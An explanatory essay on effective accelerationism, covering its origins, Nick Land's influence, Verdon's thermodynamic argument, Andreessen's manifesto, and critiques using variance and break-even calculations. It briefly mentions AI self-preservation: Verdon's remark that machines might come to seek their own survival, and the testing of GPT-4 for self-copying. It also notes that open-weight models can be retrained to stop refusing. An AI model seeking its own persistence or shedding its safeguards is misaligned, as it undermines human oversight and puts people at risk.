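# Effective accelerationism and AI founders who reject safety constraints

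## What effective accelerationism is and what it rejects

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as possible with few or no restrictions. Several well-known investors and company founders have adopted the label, and others hold the same views without using it. The word "accelerationist" applies to both groups and means anyone who argues that faster AI development is better and that caution does net harm.

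Accelerationists often use derogatory terms for their opponents, such as "doomers", for people who fear an AI catastrophe, and "decels", short for decelerationists. The opponents mostly speak of AI safety, the field that studies the dangers of AI and ways to reduce them.

### Origins

The earliest known statement of effective accelerationism is a May 2022 newsletter post by four pseudonymous Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. "Beff Jezos", whose name plays on that of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, announced the movement on Twitter the same month. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he admits that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. Many readers had no idea what he meant.

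In 2026, he said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast that the post came out of long conversations in Twitter's live audio rooms during and after the pandemic, one of which ended with the participants writing down some notes. He was working at Google at the time and felt watched there. He meant the pseudonym to make people think of Amazon instead, and he also wanted readers to judge the ideas without knowing his rank or employer.

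Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) then published a fuller text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on July 10 of that year. They started from the claim that thermodynamics favours ever more intelligent life and arrived at economic policy, arguing that the free market will find uses for a new technology better than any central authority can and that over-regulation slows civilisation down.

### Effective altruism and the fear of AI catastrophe

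The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists came to believe that advanced AI is among the greatest dangers humanity faces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to this worry in 2005, before the current technology existed.

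Developers train a modern AI system on data rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot simply read off what it has learned to aim at. Kaste (2025), reporting for the American radio network NPR, explains that this has made "alignment", keeping a system's behaviour in line with human interests, harder. The fear is that if developers built a system much more capable than people, and it pursued some other aim, it might act quickly to wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that time to prevent this is running out. Unlike most technological accidents, extinction could not be corrected afterwards. Accelerationists answer that people learn about a technology only by building and using it. That approach works well as long as people can survive the mistakes, and much of the dispute is about whether they could.

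The opposition between effective accelerationists and effective altruists is easy to exaggerate, since many effective altruists also want advanced AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* notes in passing that they often push for a slower timeline but still push for development. In late 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within a week. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* recounts that some commentators saw the affair as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow down and accelerationists who wanted to speed up.

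E/acc's founders do not reject all work on safety either. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord complaining about tweets claiming that e/acc opposes alignment research. "On the contrary, we think reliability engineering is valuable work," he wrote, and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". An engineer can work on making a model more reliable and, without contradiction, oppose any rule that would delay its release.

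### The debt to Nick Land

The second half of the name comes from an older and much stranger body of thought. In the 1970s the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that capitalism dissolves every settled form of social life, and that the radical course might be to push this process further instead of resisting it. The English philosopher Nick Land took this up in the 1990s at the University of Warwick, where he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the name "accelerationism" for these ideas in 2010, intending it as a criticism.

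Land dropped the hope that the process might lead somewhere better than capitalism. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* summarises his view as being that capital has absorbed every attempt to steer it towards another end, especially the left's. In a 2017 essay that Blaze Media quotes, he saw no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Land believes that digital superintelligence will kill everyone, and some of his followers in San Francisco ask whether one might work to bring it on sooner.

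E/acc took from Land the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence. The *Notes* credit him with it, and Beff Jezos said on Hsu's podcast that he is "Landian" in the sense that he regards capitalism as literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking.

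The two doctrines differ on what people can do and what they can hope for. Land's process does not depend on human intentions, whereas e/acc tells its followers that they have more power over the world than they think and should go and build something. It promises them longer lives, cheap energy and settlements on other planets. XG, a writer on accelerationist theory, concluded in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that the new movement was "rubbish", a rebranding of market optimism for the age of AI. This is a fair description of e/acc's economic policy, but it fits less well with what the founders wrote about machines succeeding humans, which plainly shows Land's influence.

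Militant accelerationism, a third use of the word, is unrelated to the other two. It is a white supremacist doctrine whose adherents use terrorism to inflame racial conflict and bring about the collapse of society, in the hope of founding a white ethnostate. It shares a word and the general idea of hastening something with e/acc, whose programme is commercial and technological. The term "accelerationists" here does not refer to the militant kind.

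### From Twitter joke to Silicon Valley label

For its first months, e/acc was a small online subculture. Its audience changed when ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 brought AI and the debate over its safety to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed.

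The New Atlantis treats e/acc as a reaction to technologists warning the public about their own work, which the movement's supporters found disheartening. Prominent people who took up the movement during 2023 included Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, the Notion co-founder Chris Prucha, the Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Some added "e/acc" to their names or profiles online. That October, Andreessen published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which brought similar ideas to far more readers. In an informal Twitter poll about their politics, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

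Anyone can add "e/acc" to a profile, so the label is a poor guide to how much of the doctrine a person accepts. Many people who adopted it did not work on AI. The New Atlantis suggests that for them e/acc was a protest against a decade of public hostility to the technology industry.

Supporters described the movement as leaderless, but its most recognisable voice was Beff Jezos, who had some 67,000 Twitter followers according to Studio Dirt. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former quantum-computing engineer at Google, as Mollman (2023) reported that month in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*. Verdon had left Google to found Extropic, an AI hardware start-up that stood to gain from the unrestrained AI development he advocated. The company announced $14.1 million in early funding that same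 December.

Verdon has acknowledged that his Beff Jezos persona exaggerated. On Hsu's podcast he explained that Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes, so he took the extreme opposite to the prevailing opinion, wherever his own views fell between safety and "unfettered acceleration". He called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character". He also said that some regulation of AI might eventually be right, though he thinks none is best for now. His tweets are therefore weak evidence of what he would do if he controlled a dangerous system, and the same caution applies to other founders' slogans.

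### What accelerationists object to

A safety constraint is anything that slows or limits an AI system because of its dangers. The four main kinds differ in who imposes them and how easily a developer can drop them.

- A law binds every developer within its reach. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose.
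- A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, which can also rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its first version of 2023, committed the firm to hold back models that reached certain dangerous capabilities until it had matching protections in place.
- Testing before release can delay or change a product. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examine whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The testers found it ineffective at this.
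- Safeguards in the model act each time somebody uses it. The most familiar is the refusal, in which a model declines a request, usually because its developer trained it to treat such requests as harmful. A chatbot that will not explain how to make a nerve agent is an example.

Most arguments about these constraints concern frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. Their developers commonly publish a safety framework and system cards. In the framework, a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one in 2023. A system card describes a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can compare it with the framework to see whether the company did what it promised.

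Some developers release open weights, letting anyone download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can then neither recall the model nor supervise its use, and a user with modest skill can often train it to stop refusing requests. This makes open release contentious. Verdon favours it as a way to spread AI power, while many people in AI safety regard it as the one decision a developer can never reverse.

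Effective accelerationism (e/acc) also rejects pacing, the deliberate slowing or timing of frontier development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The 2023 letter proposed an extreme form of pacing. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, likes technology but doesn't reject pacing outright. He proposes an alternative to e/acc called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies and treat the rest with care.

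Verdon's own objections go beyond legislation. He wants the American constitutional protection of free speech to cover "synthetic speech", and he wants a right to own AI computing power modelled on the right to bear arms. He also accused Anthropic of having its model Fable quietly sabotage knowledge about machine learning, which he called a very bad precedent. Anthropic had chosen the safeguard he was criticizing without any government involvement.

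### Three ways of rejecting constraints

People who agree in opposing constraints may do so for quite different reasons, and their reasons call for different replies.

Some think the danger is negligible. Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that people who fear AI project human greed and aggression onto machines that have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He said present systems start up, do some work from a set of notes and shut down again. Evidence could overturn this empirical claim, and Verdon partly concedes this, adding that machines might come to seek their own survival if their design changed.

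Others accept that AI could do terrible harm but think that caution makes things worse. They argue that a ban on dangerous AI would need an authority strong enough to watch every computer on Earth, and that whoever controlled that authority would control everyone else. Verdon says he would rather die than see that happen. He also believes that people who dwell on catastrophe help to bring it about. Judging the argument requires comparing the danger of AI with the danger of concentrated power. The argument is much stronger against a worldwide licensing regime, which concentrates power, than against a small company's decision to test its own model before release, which hardly does.

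The remaining position is that it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to replace humans. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and said that intelligence would have to move into other materials to reach the stars. Four years later Verdon spoke of humans who change their genes, humans who merge with machines, and machines with no tie to humanity, and said that he was at peace with all these paths. He added that he hopes for a symbiosis and wants to avoid needless suffering on the way. This disagreement is about what is worth preserving, so no laboratory test could settle it. Someone who holds the view in its strong form could accept everything Soares predicts and see no reason to stop.

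These positions are compatible, and Verdon put forward all three in a single conversation. Holding all three makes him hard to argue against, because evidence that a model is dangerous counts against the claim that the danger is negligible but doesn't affect the argument about concentrated power.

Founders who hold these positions also have reason to behave differently. One who thinks the danger is imaginary should regard safety testing as a waste of money unless customers ask for it. One who fears concentrated power has reason to publish open weights and fight licensing laws, but could still test models carefully and train them to refuse help with weapons. One who is content to see machines take over would have little reason of principle to do either. In practice, customers, investors, courts and competitors put pressure on all of them, and that pressure may matter more than their beliefs.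 It is therefore an open question whether those beliefs change what founders build, whom they hire, what they release and which laws they fight.

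## The argument from physics and evolution

The founders of e/acc presented their programme as a consequence of physics. If every step of the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* held, people who want to slow AI down would be working against a law of nature. The two authors described the text as quickly assembled notes, so gaps would be unsurprising, but Verdon has kept repeating its main claims.

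### The steps of the argument

The reasoning in the *Notes* runs roughly as follows.

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself so as to capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does it better.
2. Several copies of an organism use up free energy faster than one, which explains why life reproduces. Evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
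3. Intelligence helps the process along, because an intelligent organism can spot patterns that lead it to new resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.
4. Intelligent beings form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, and so it is itself a form of intelligence.
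5. A central authority cannot steer such a system well. It sees only part of what is going on, relies on crude models and tends to suppress variety to make its own task easier. A theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher links variety to the speed of adaptation, so suppressing variety slows civilisation down.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and to reach it intelligence will have to move out of biological bodies.

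Verdon later made a stronger argument from physics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), he said that arrangements of matter that dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely", and that by the laws of physics the future would be "better and grander statistically". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which Beff Jezos said that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In 2026, Verdon told Hsu that progress follows from a generalised second law of thermodynamics and is inevitable.

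### What England's inequality implies

England's work is serious physics. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asked how much heat a bacterium must give off when it makes a copy of itself. He derived a lower limit from an inequality that applies to many other changes as well. Its general form is:

ΔS ≥ ln [ P(I → II) / P(II → I) ]

Here I and II are two conditions of a system, such as a dish of nutrients with one bacterium in it and the same dish with two. P(I → II) is the probability that the system goes from I to II in a given time, and P(II → I) is the probability that it goes back in the same time. ΔS is the total entropy (roughly, disorder) that the change adds to the system and its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If going back is a million times less likely than going forward, the change must produce at least ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, units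 of entropy. England called his result "simply a precise statement of the Second Law of Thermodynamics", the law that total entropy does not decrease.

The inequality sets a minimum on the entropy produced by changes that are hard to undo. It does not imply that changes which produce more entropy are more likely to happen. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle, who rederived England's relation on different assumptions in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), wrote only that a replicator which dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster".

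The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which England built on. Crooks compared a process with the same process run backwards. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a billiard table. Friction turns the motion of the balls into heat, so the chance of a whole shot reversing itself is almost zero. This doesn't help predict which shot the player will choose, but e/acc makes that kind of prediction when it claims to know which of many possible futures will come about.

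In a later paper, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, which the *Notes* cite, England did compare different outcomes. As the LessWrong essay explains, he found that a system tends towards outcomes with high average dissipation and with consistent dissipation across the routes that lead to them. But it also tends towards thermal equilibrium, in which nothing lives, and towards outcomes from which it could more easily return. E/acc's reading is therefore right only if the other factors are equal.

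Everything else is rarely equal. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a tree on a plot that only light and heat can enter or leave. The tree turns some of the sunlight into sugar and later burns the sugar, so all the energy ends up as heat, which bare soil would have produced directly. The tree's ability to capture energy gives it no advantage, and it eventually dies and rots. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth but has no life. The universe as a whole, as far as anyone knows, receives no energy from outside, so England's assumptions do not cover it.

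The inequality does not determine how fast anything happens either. Diamond is less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions, but diamond rings do not turn into graphite because the atoms would first have to break strong bonds. England hoped to connect heat with rates of growth and decay in living things. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) accepts the general inequality but argues that this application fails. Bacteria do not die by turning back into the food they grew from, so their growth and death are separate processes with no fixed thermodynamic link. Putting the observed death rate of *E. coli* into the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, while England estimates that a dividing cell actually produces about 330 billion. The limit is too loose to predict the growth of a bacterium, and even less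 able to predict that of an economy.

This physics gives no special role to intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in its surroundings, and bacteria have done so for more than three billion years without brains.

England has at times encouraged the grander reading himself. In a 2014 Scientific American article, he proposed that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". By 2020 he was more careful. He told Nautilus that dissipative adaptation sometimes leads a system to absorb more and more energy and sometimes to stop absorbing it altogether, and that he had not yet managed to apply his ideas rigorously to living cells. He also wrote an article for the same issue, *Why Physics Can’t Tell Us What Life Is*, with a subtitle denying that first principles can explain life's origin.

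Jeremy England does not appear to have commented publicly on e/acc. In Mindscape's *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, he said he did not want his work used to promote views he did not share, but he was talking about people who set science against religion. His remark to Nautilus that describing a person as a collection of atoms should not replace describing them as "a moral being" is more relevant to e/acc.

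### Markets, Fisher's theorem and variance

The economic part of the argument is stronger and does not depend on the physics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can know what millions of buyers and sellers know, and that prices carry some of this knowledge between them. "A form of intelligence" is a reasonable description of that process. But prices leave out harms to people who are not part of the transaction. A factory that poisons a river pays nothing for the damage unless a law or a court makes it pay. Legal liability could not work this way for human extinction, because no one would survive to sue. A market can therefore be excellent at finding uses for AI and still do too little to prevent the worst outcomes.

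The *Notes* cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to show that variety matters. They state it as a rule that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher's 1930 version is narrower. It covers only the change caused by natural selection, with the environment held fixed, and sets this equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, meaning the variance due to the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on reliably. Harmful mutations or a worsening climate can therefore lower average fitness without contradicting the theorem.

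More variance is not always better. Suppose each organism in a population leaves one surviving copy of itself, so average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0. A lethal, heritable defect then appears in a tenth of them. Average fitness falls to 0.9 and the variance rises to 0.09. If generations don't overlap, selection then raises average fitness by the variance divided by average fitness, here 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1. This rapid improvement only brings average fitness back to 1, and the population is now a tenth smaller.

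Verdon told Hsu that variance limits how fast a population can adapt, and that people need a great deal of it because the world is changing ever faster. A theorem that assumes a fixed environment cannot establish this. His comparison of genetic variety to hedging one's bets was sounder. Desert plants hedge by leaving some of their seeds dormant each year, which reduces their growth in wet years but keeps a drought from wiping them out. Advocates of safety constraints propose much the same trade for AI, accepting lower average growth to avoid extinction.

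Verdon's main argument comes from computer science. A program searching for the best solution has to divide its time between exploiting the best option it has found and exploring others. Verdon says that "doomers" want to kill variance so that they can feel in control, and that this would end exploration. Free markets send out many searchers at once. Hsu, who largely agrees with him, suggested that opponents would welcome as much variance as possible, provided the risk of disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs come from the same rare extremes as disasters.

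### A worked example

Suppose a civilisation starts with wealth of 1 and follows a policy for 50 rounds. Under a cautious policy, its wealth grows by 5% a round and ends at 1.05^50, or about 11. Under a bold policy, its wealth grows by 15% a round, but each round carries a 3% chance of a loss, such as human extinction, that permanently reduces its wealth to zero. It survives all 50 rounds with a probability of 0.97^50, or about 22%, and then has wealth of 1.15^50, or about 1,084. The bold policy's average final wealth across all outcomes is about 236.

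The table adds two variations. In one, the civilisation survives a bad round but loses half its wealth. In the other, it spends five cautious rounds removing the danger completely, then is bold for the remaining 45. The median is the result that half of all histories reach or exceed.

| Policy | Chance of surviving 50 rounds | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 11 | 11 |
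| Bold, with a 3% risk of ruin per round | 22% | 236 | 0 |
| Bold, with a 3% risk of losing half per round | 100% | 461 | 471 |
| Cautious for 5 rounds, then bold without the risk | 100% | 688 | 688 |

The bold policy's average is about twenty times the cautious policy's, but the bold policy ends in ruin in about 78% of histories. All of its average comes from the 22% or so that avoid ruin.

Verdon's argument works well when people can recover from losses. If a bad round destroys only half of what the civilisation has, the bold policy beats the cautious one in more than 99% of histories. The argument also works when failures are separate. An investor who backs a hundred companies, each independently following the original bold policy, can expect about 22 to survive and together be worth far more than a hundred cautious ones. Verdon cites San Francisco's start-up scene as evidence for variance,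 and he is right about start-ups, because when one fails, its founders can try again and its rivals carry on.

Humanity has no such portfolio. If one company's mistake could kill everybody, each additional company increases the danger. Ten developers that each impose a 0.3% risk on the whole world per round produce a combined risk of about 3% per round. Verdon also compares accelerationists to investors whose wealth compounds because they take calculated risks, but such investors do not stake everything they have on each round.

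The example also weakens his claim that nobody can limit the disasters without losing the breakthroughs. That depends on the constraint. A ban on training any new model would prevent both, but testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, then adding a safeguard against that use, would not affect most drug discovery. The last row of the table supports pacing, since a short delay that removes the danger gives almost three times the bold policy's average with no chance of ruin. But this assumes the delay works. If five rounds of caution left the risk as high as before, they would only have reduced growth.

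A person who cares only about the average should still prefer the bold policy to permanent caution. But Verdon told Hsu that he has a different goal, which is to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it lasts. On that measure the bold policy is much worse, since survival under it averages about 25 of the 50 rounds.

All of this depends on invented numbers. At a risk of 0.1% per round, the bold policy would survive in 95% of histories, and many people would choose it. Caution could also be dangerous. Verdon imagines a stagnant Earth that an asteroid destroys because its people never developed the technology to stop it. This is a good objection to permanent stagnation, but it hardly applies to a delay of some years, because the last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction struck 66 million years ago.

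### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the universe did favour the spread of intelligence, it would not follow that people should help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be. A reader made the same objection in a comment on the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to return its nutrients to the soil.

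Accelerationists can reply that resistance is futile, whatever anyone thinks of the outcome. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress," Verdon told Hsu, and his slogan is "accelerate or die". The LessWrong essay points out that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If progress were a law like gravity, it would not need a movement to support it. Verdon also fears that regulators could bring about a new dark age, so he must think that people can stop progress, at least for a time. His more careful claim is that things improve "on a sufficient timescale", with fluctuations along the way, but a fluctuation in the history of the universe could easily last longer than humans have existed.

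Without the physics, "accelerate or die" becomes the claim that groups that slow down will lose to competitors that do not. That may often be true, and it gives a group a reason to keep up with its rivals, but it does not show that the winner will be good.

Verdon also tries to close the gap by redefining what is good. He told Hsu that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist. He would rather measure persistence directly by the free energy a civilisation captures, using the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. He worries that maximising pleasure would lead to drugs and slot machines, which is a fair objection to maximising it without limit. His alternative has the same fault, because a star surrounded by machines that do nothing of interest to anyone would score very highly. Preferring persistence to happiness is a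 moral choice rather than a finding of physics, even if persistence is measured in joules.

### The claim that fear of doom is self-fulfilling

Verdon's other main argument is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because it holds that people's beliefs strongly shape the future. He calls fear of AI catastrophe "hyperstitious", a term from Nick Land's circle for ideas that help to make themselves true. People steer the world towards what they expect, he says, so those who dwell on doom make it more likely. He told Hsu that its likelihood would be "much lower" if they stopped thinking about it.

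This argument has some merit, since researchers who study how a virus could become more dangerous may create one that escapes from the laboratory. Verdon also argues that the leaders of AI companies came to see human-level AI as a product worth building because warnings about it vividly described how powerful it would be. The interviewer John Greer reminded him that Sam Altman had credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a part in this. Verdon adds that if machines ever want to survive, people who talk of bombing data centres will give them reason to treat humans as enemies.

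These examples show that some reactions to a danger can make it worse, but not that ignoring a danger makes it smaller. In 1974 scientists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. The scientists' warning helped prevent the damage they predicted. Developers' optimism would not remove a flaw in an AI system that nobody had looked for.

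Verdon does not apply the rule consistently either. When Hsu asked him to describe the future he feared most, in which a central authority controls AI, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case he gave anyone ideas. He then described it at length. He evidently believes that warning about concentrated power can help prevent it, just as people who warn about AI catastrophe believe their warnings can help prevent that. His advice about optimism makes more sense for founders, who will not start a difficult company unless they expect it to work. He credits his own optimism for the progress of his company, Extropic, but founders who were just as optimistic and failed are less likely to be interviewed on podcasts.

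### Indifference to human replacement

The *Notes* treat a preference for the human form as a prejudice that people will one day regard as they now regard the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The *Notes* also argue that humans would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared its successors. Verdon told Hsu that selection produced the human wish to continue, since creatures without it left no descendants. He wants a morality that gives no special weight to what a mind is made of, and he thinks people should consider how to align human culture with the survival of machines, as well as how to align machines with human wishes.

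He also argues that nobody can preserve humanity as it is, because evolution would continue even if every machine were switched off. Humans will lose out in a changing world unless they change fast enough to keep up, and changing that fast would turn them into something else.

Much of this is reasonable, and many philosophers would agree that a conscious machine could matter as much as a conscious human. But the comparison with geocentrism fails because a person who wants their children to live is not making a factual error. Evolution can replace a species over thousands of generations without cutting anyone's life short, whereas an AI that wiped out humanity would kill everyone alive. Learning that an equally valuable child was born elsewhere does not console parents whose child has died, and an equally valuable machine would not console them either.

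The founders' indifference also depends on the machines being conscious, for which they offer little evidence. The *Notes* dismiss the worry about intelligent machines with no inner life on the grounds that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious ones. England's work doesn't support this, because neither his inequality nor his later formula has a term for experience. By 2026 Verdon was telling Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. If that is a reason to disregard suffering, it is also a reason to disregard "the light of consciousness", which the *Notes* propose carrying to the stars.

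## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the claim that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen's case for faster AI is about human welfare, so it could be right even if all of Verdon's physics were wrong. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994 and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2009. On October 16, 2023, the firm published his essay of about 5,000 words, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which many sentences begin "We believe". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is mostly about economic growth. Only two sentences make the claim with the most moral force, that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that these deaths are "a form of murder".

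### Growth, markets and the intelligence loop

Andreessen starts from the view that "everything good is downstream of growth". He lists three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever.

Andreessen bases his case for markets on Friedrich Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, as the founders of e/acc did. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. Andreessen takes this to mean that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Nick Land.

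This machine runs on intelligence and energy. Cheap energy powers more computing, and better AI finds ways to produce more energy. Andreessen wants to "drive them both to infinity". He would raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it a thousandfold. Physical goods would come to cost as little as pencils, and the Earth could support 50 billion people.

Unlike the e/acc founders, Andreessen is not indifferent to whether humans are replaced. He says the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and insists that people will always be the masters of technology. His position is easier to test than Verdon's because he wants the human population to reach 50 billion, which gives him good reason to care whether AI might kill the eight billion people alive now.

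Most economists would accept that technology drives long-run growth and that inventors capture little of its value. Some of Andreessen's other claims are much weaker. He says comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. David Ricardo's theory shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. And if inventors really keep only 2% of the benefits, the natural conclusion is that governments should subsidise research, but the figure doesn't help settle how much harm an inventor should be free to risk.

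### Enemies and patron saints

In a long passage of the manifesto headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that a "mass demoralization campaign" has used these ideas against technology and life for sixty years. His list of the campaign's names begins with "existential risk" and includes "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the technology industry's name for the teams that deal with abuse on its platforms. He also calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". This is roughly the rule that people should hold back from an activity that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe.

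These ideas have little in common. Some advocates of "de-growth" want a smaller economy, while many people who worry about existential risk want AI to make the world vastly richer but fear that it will kill everyone first. Risk management is routine at airlines and banks, which are not generally considered hostile to technology. By grouping these ideas under one heading, Andreessen avoids saying how likely an AI catastrophe is. He promises to explain to the people captured by them that "their fears are unwarranted", but the essay doesn't explain why fears about AI are unwarranted.

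The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, objected that he was a techno-optimist too. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he described optimism as working on the risks so that the promised benefits arrive, and said Andreessen was treating people who did that work as the enemy.

The essay ends with an alphabetical list of more than fifty "patron saints". @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the @ sign sorts before the letter A. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter name at the time. He calls his own position "accelerationism" and defines it as the deliberate propulsion of technological development.

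Andreessen has stood by the essay. He discussed it that same month on a podcast with his business partner Ben Horowitz, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), which their firm re-released on January 1, 2026. By then his complaints had become more political. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had described a future with two or three large AI companies under close government control and had advised him against funding AI start-ups. His political spending and his argument that big companies use regulation to shut out small ones are separate from the question of whether delay causes deaths.

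### What caution can cost

Caution has killed people before, and Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. His history is shaky, because the precautionary principle grew largely out of West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s and not, as he says, out of a wish to stop nuclear power. But his larger point is strong. Burning coal pollutes the air and kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear reactors do, even counting the Chernobyl disaster. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. When countries abandoned plans for reactors and burned coal instead, more people died, without knowing that a planning decision was the cause.

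The same could happen with AI. Victims of a dangerous product can be identified and represented in court, but nobody can identify the patient whom an undiscovered drug would have saved. So officials and voters tend to notice deaths caused by products and overlook deaths caused by delay. Andreessen is right to correct for this bias.

"Murder" is still the wrong word, because murderers intend to kill, while people who want to delay AI intend to prevent deaths. If failing to save people counted as murder, an investor who funded a social network instead of buying malaria nets would be guilty too. It also can't be true that every delay to AI increases deaths overall, since one that stopped an AI from helping someone start a pandemic would save lives.

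Nuclear power also differs from advanced AI in that a reactor accident, though terrible, leaves almost all of humanity alive to learn from it, whereas advanced AI could cause extinction, which is irreversible. Any comparison of the two sides has to count both the deaths from waiting and the risk of extinction.

### The break-even sum

According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year. The world's population is about 8.2 billion. Suppose that an advanced AI would put an end to all these deaths, and that governments delay it by a year. The delay costs 62 million lives. If the AI carries some risk of killing everyone, and the year of extra work lowers that risk by *x*, the delay also saves 8.2 billion times *x* lives on average. The two are equal when

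*x* = 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%.

A year's delay therefore saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.24%. If the reduction is smaller, the delay leads to more deaths than it prevents.

This first version is very generous to Andreessen, because no one expects AI to prevent every death. The table shows the threshold under other assumptions.

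| What AI would do | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 62 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.76 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.08 points |
| Prevent only road deaths | 1.2 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.015 points |
| Give each dying person 10 more years | 620 million life-years | 328 billion life-years | 0.19 points |
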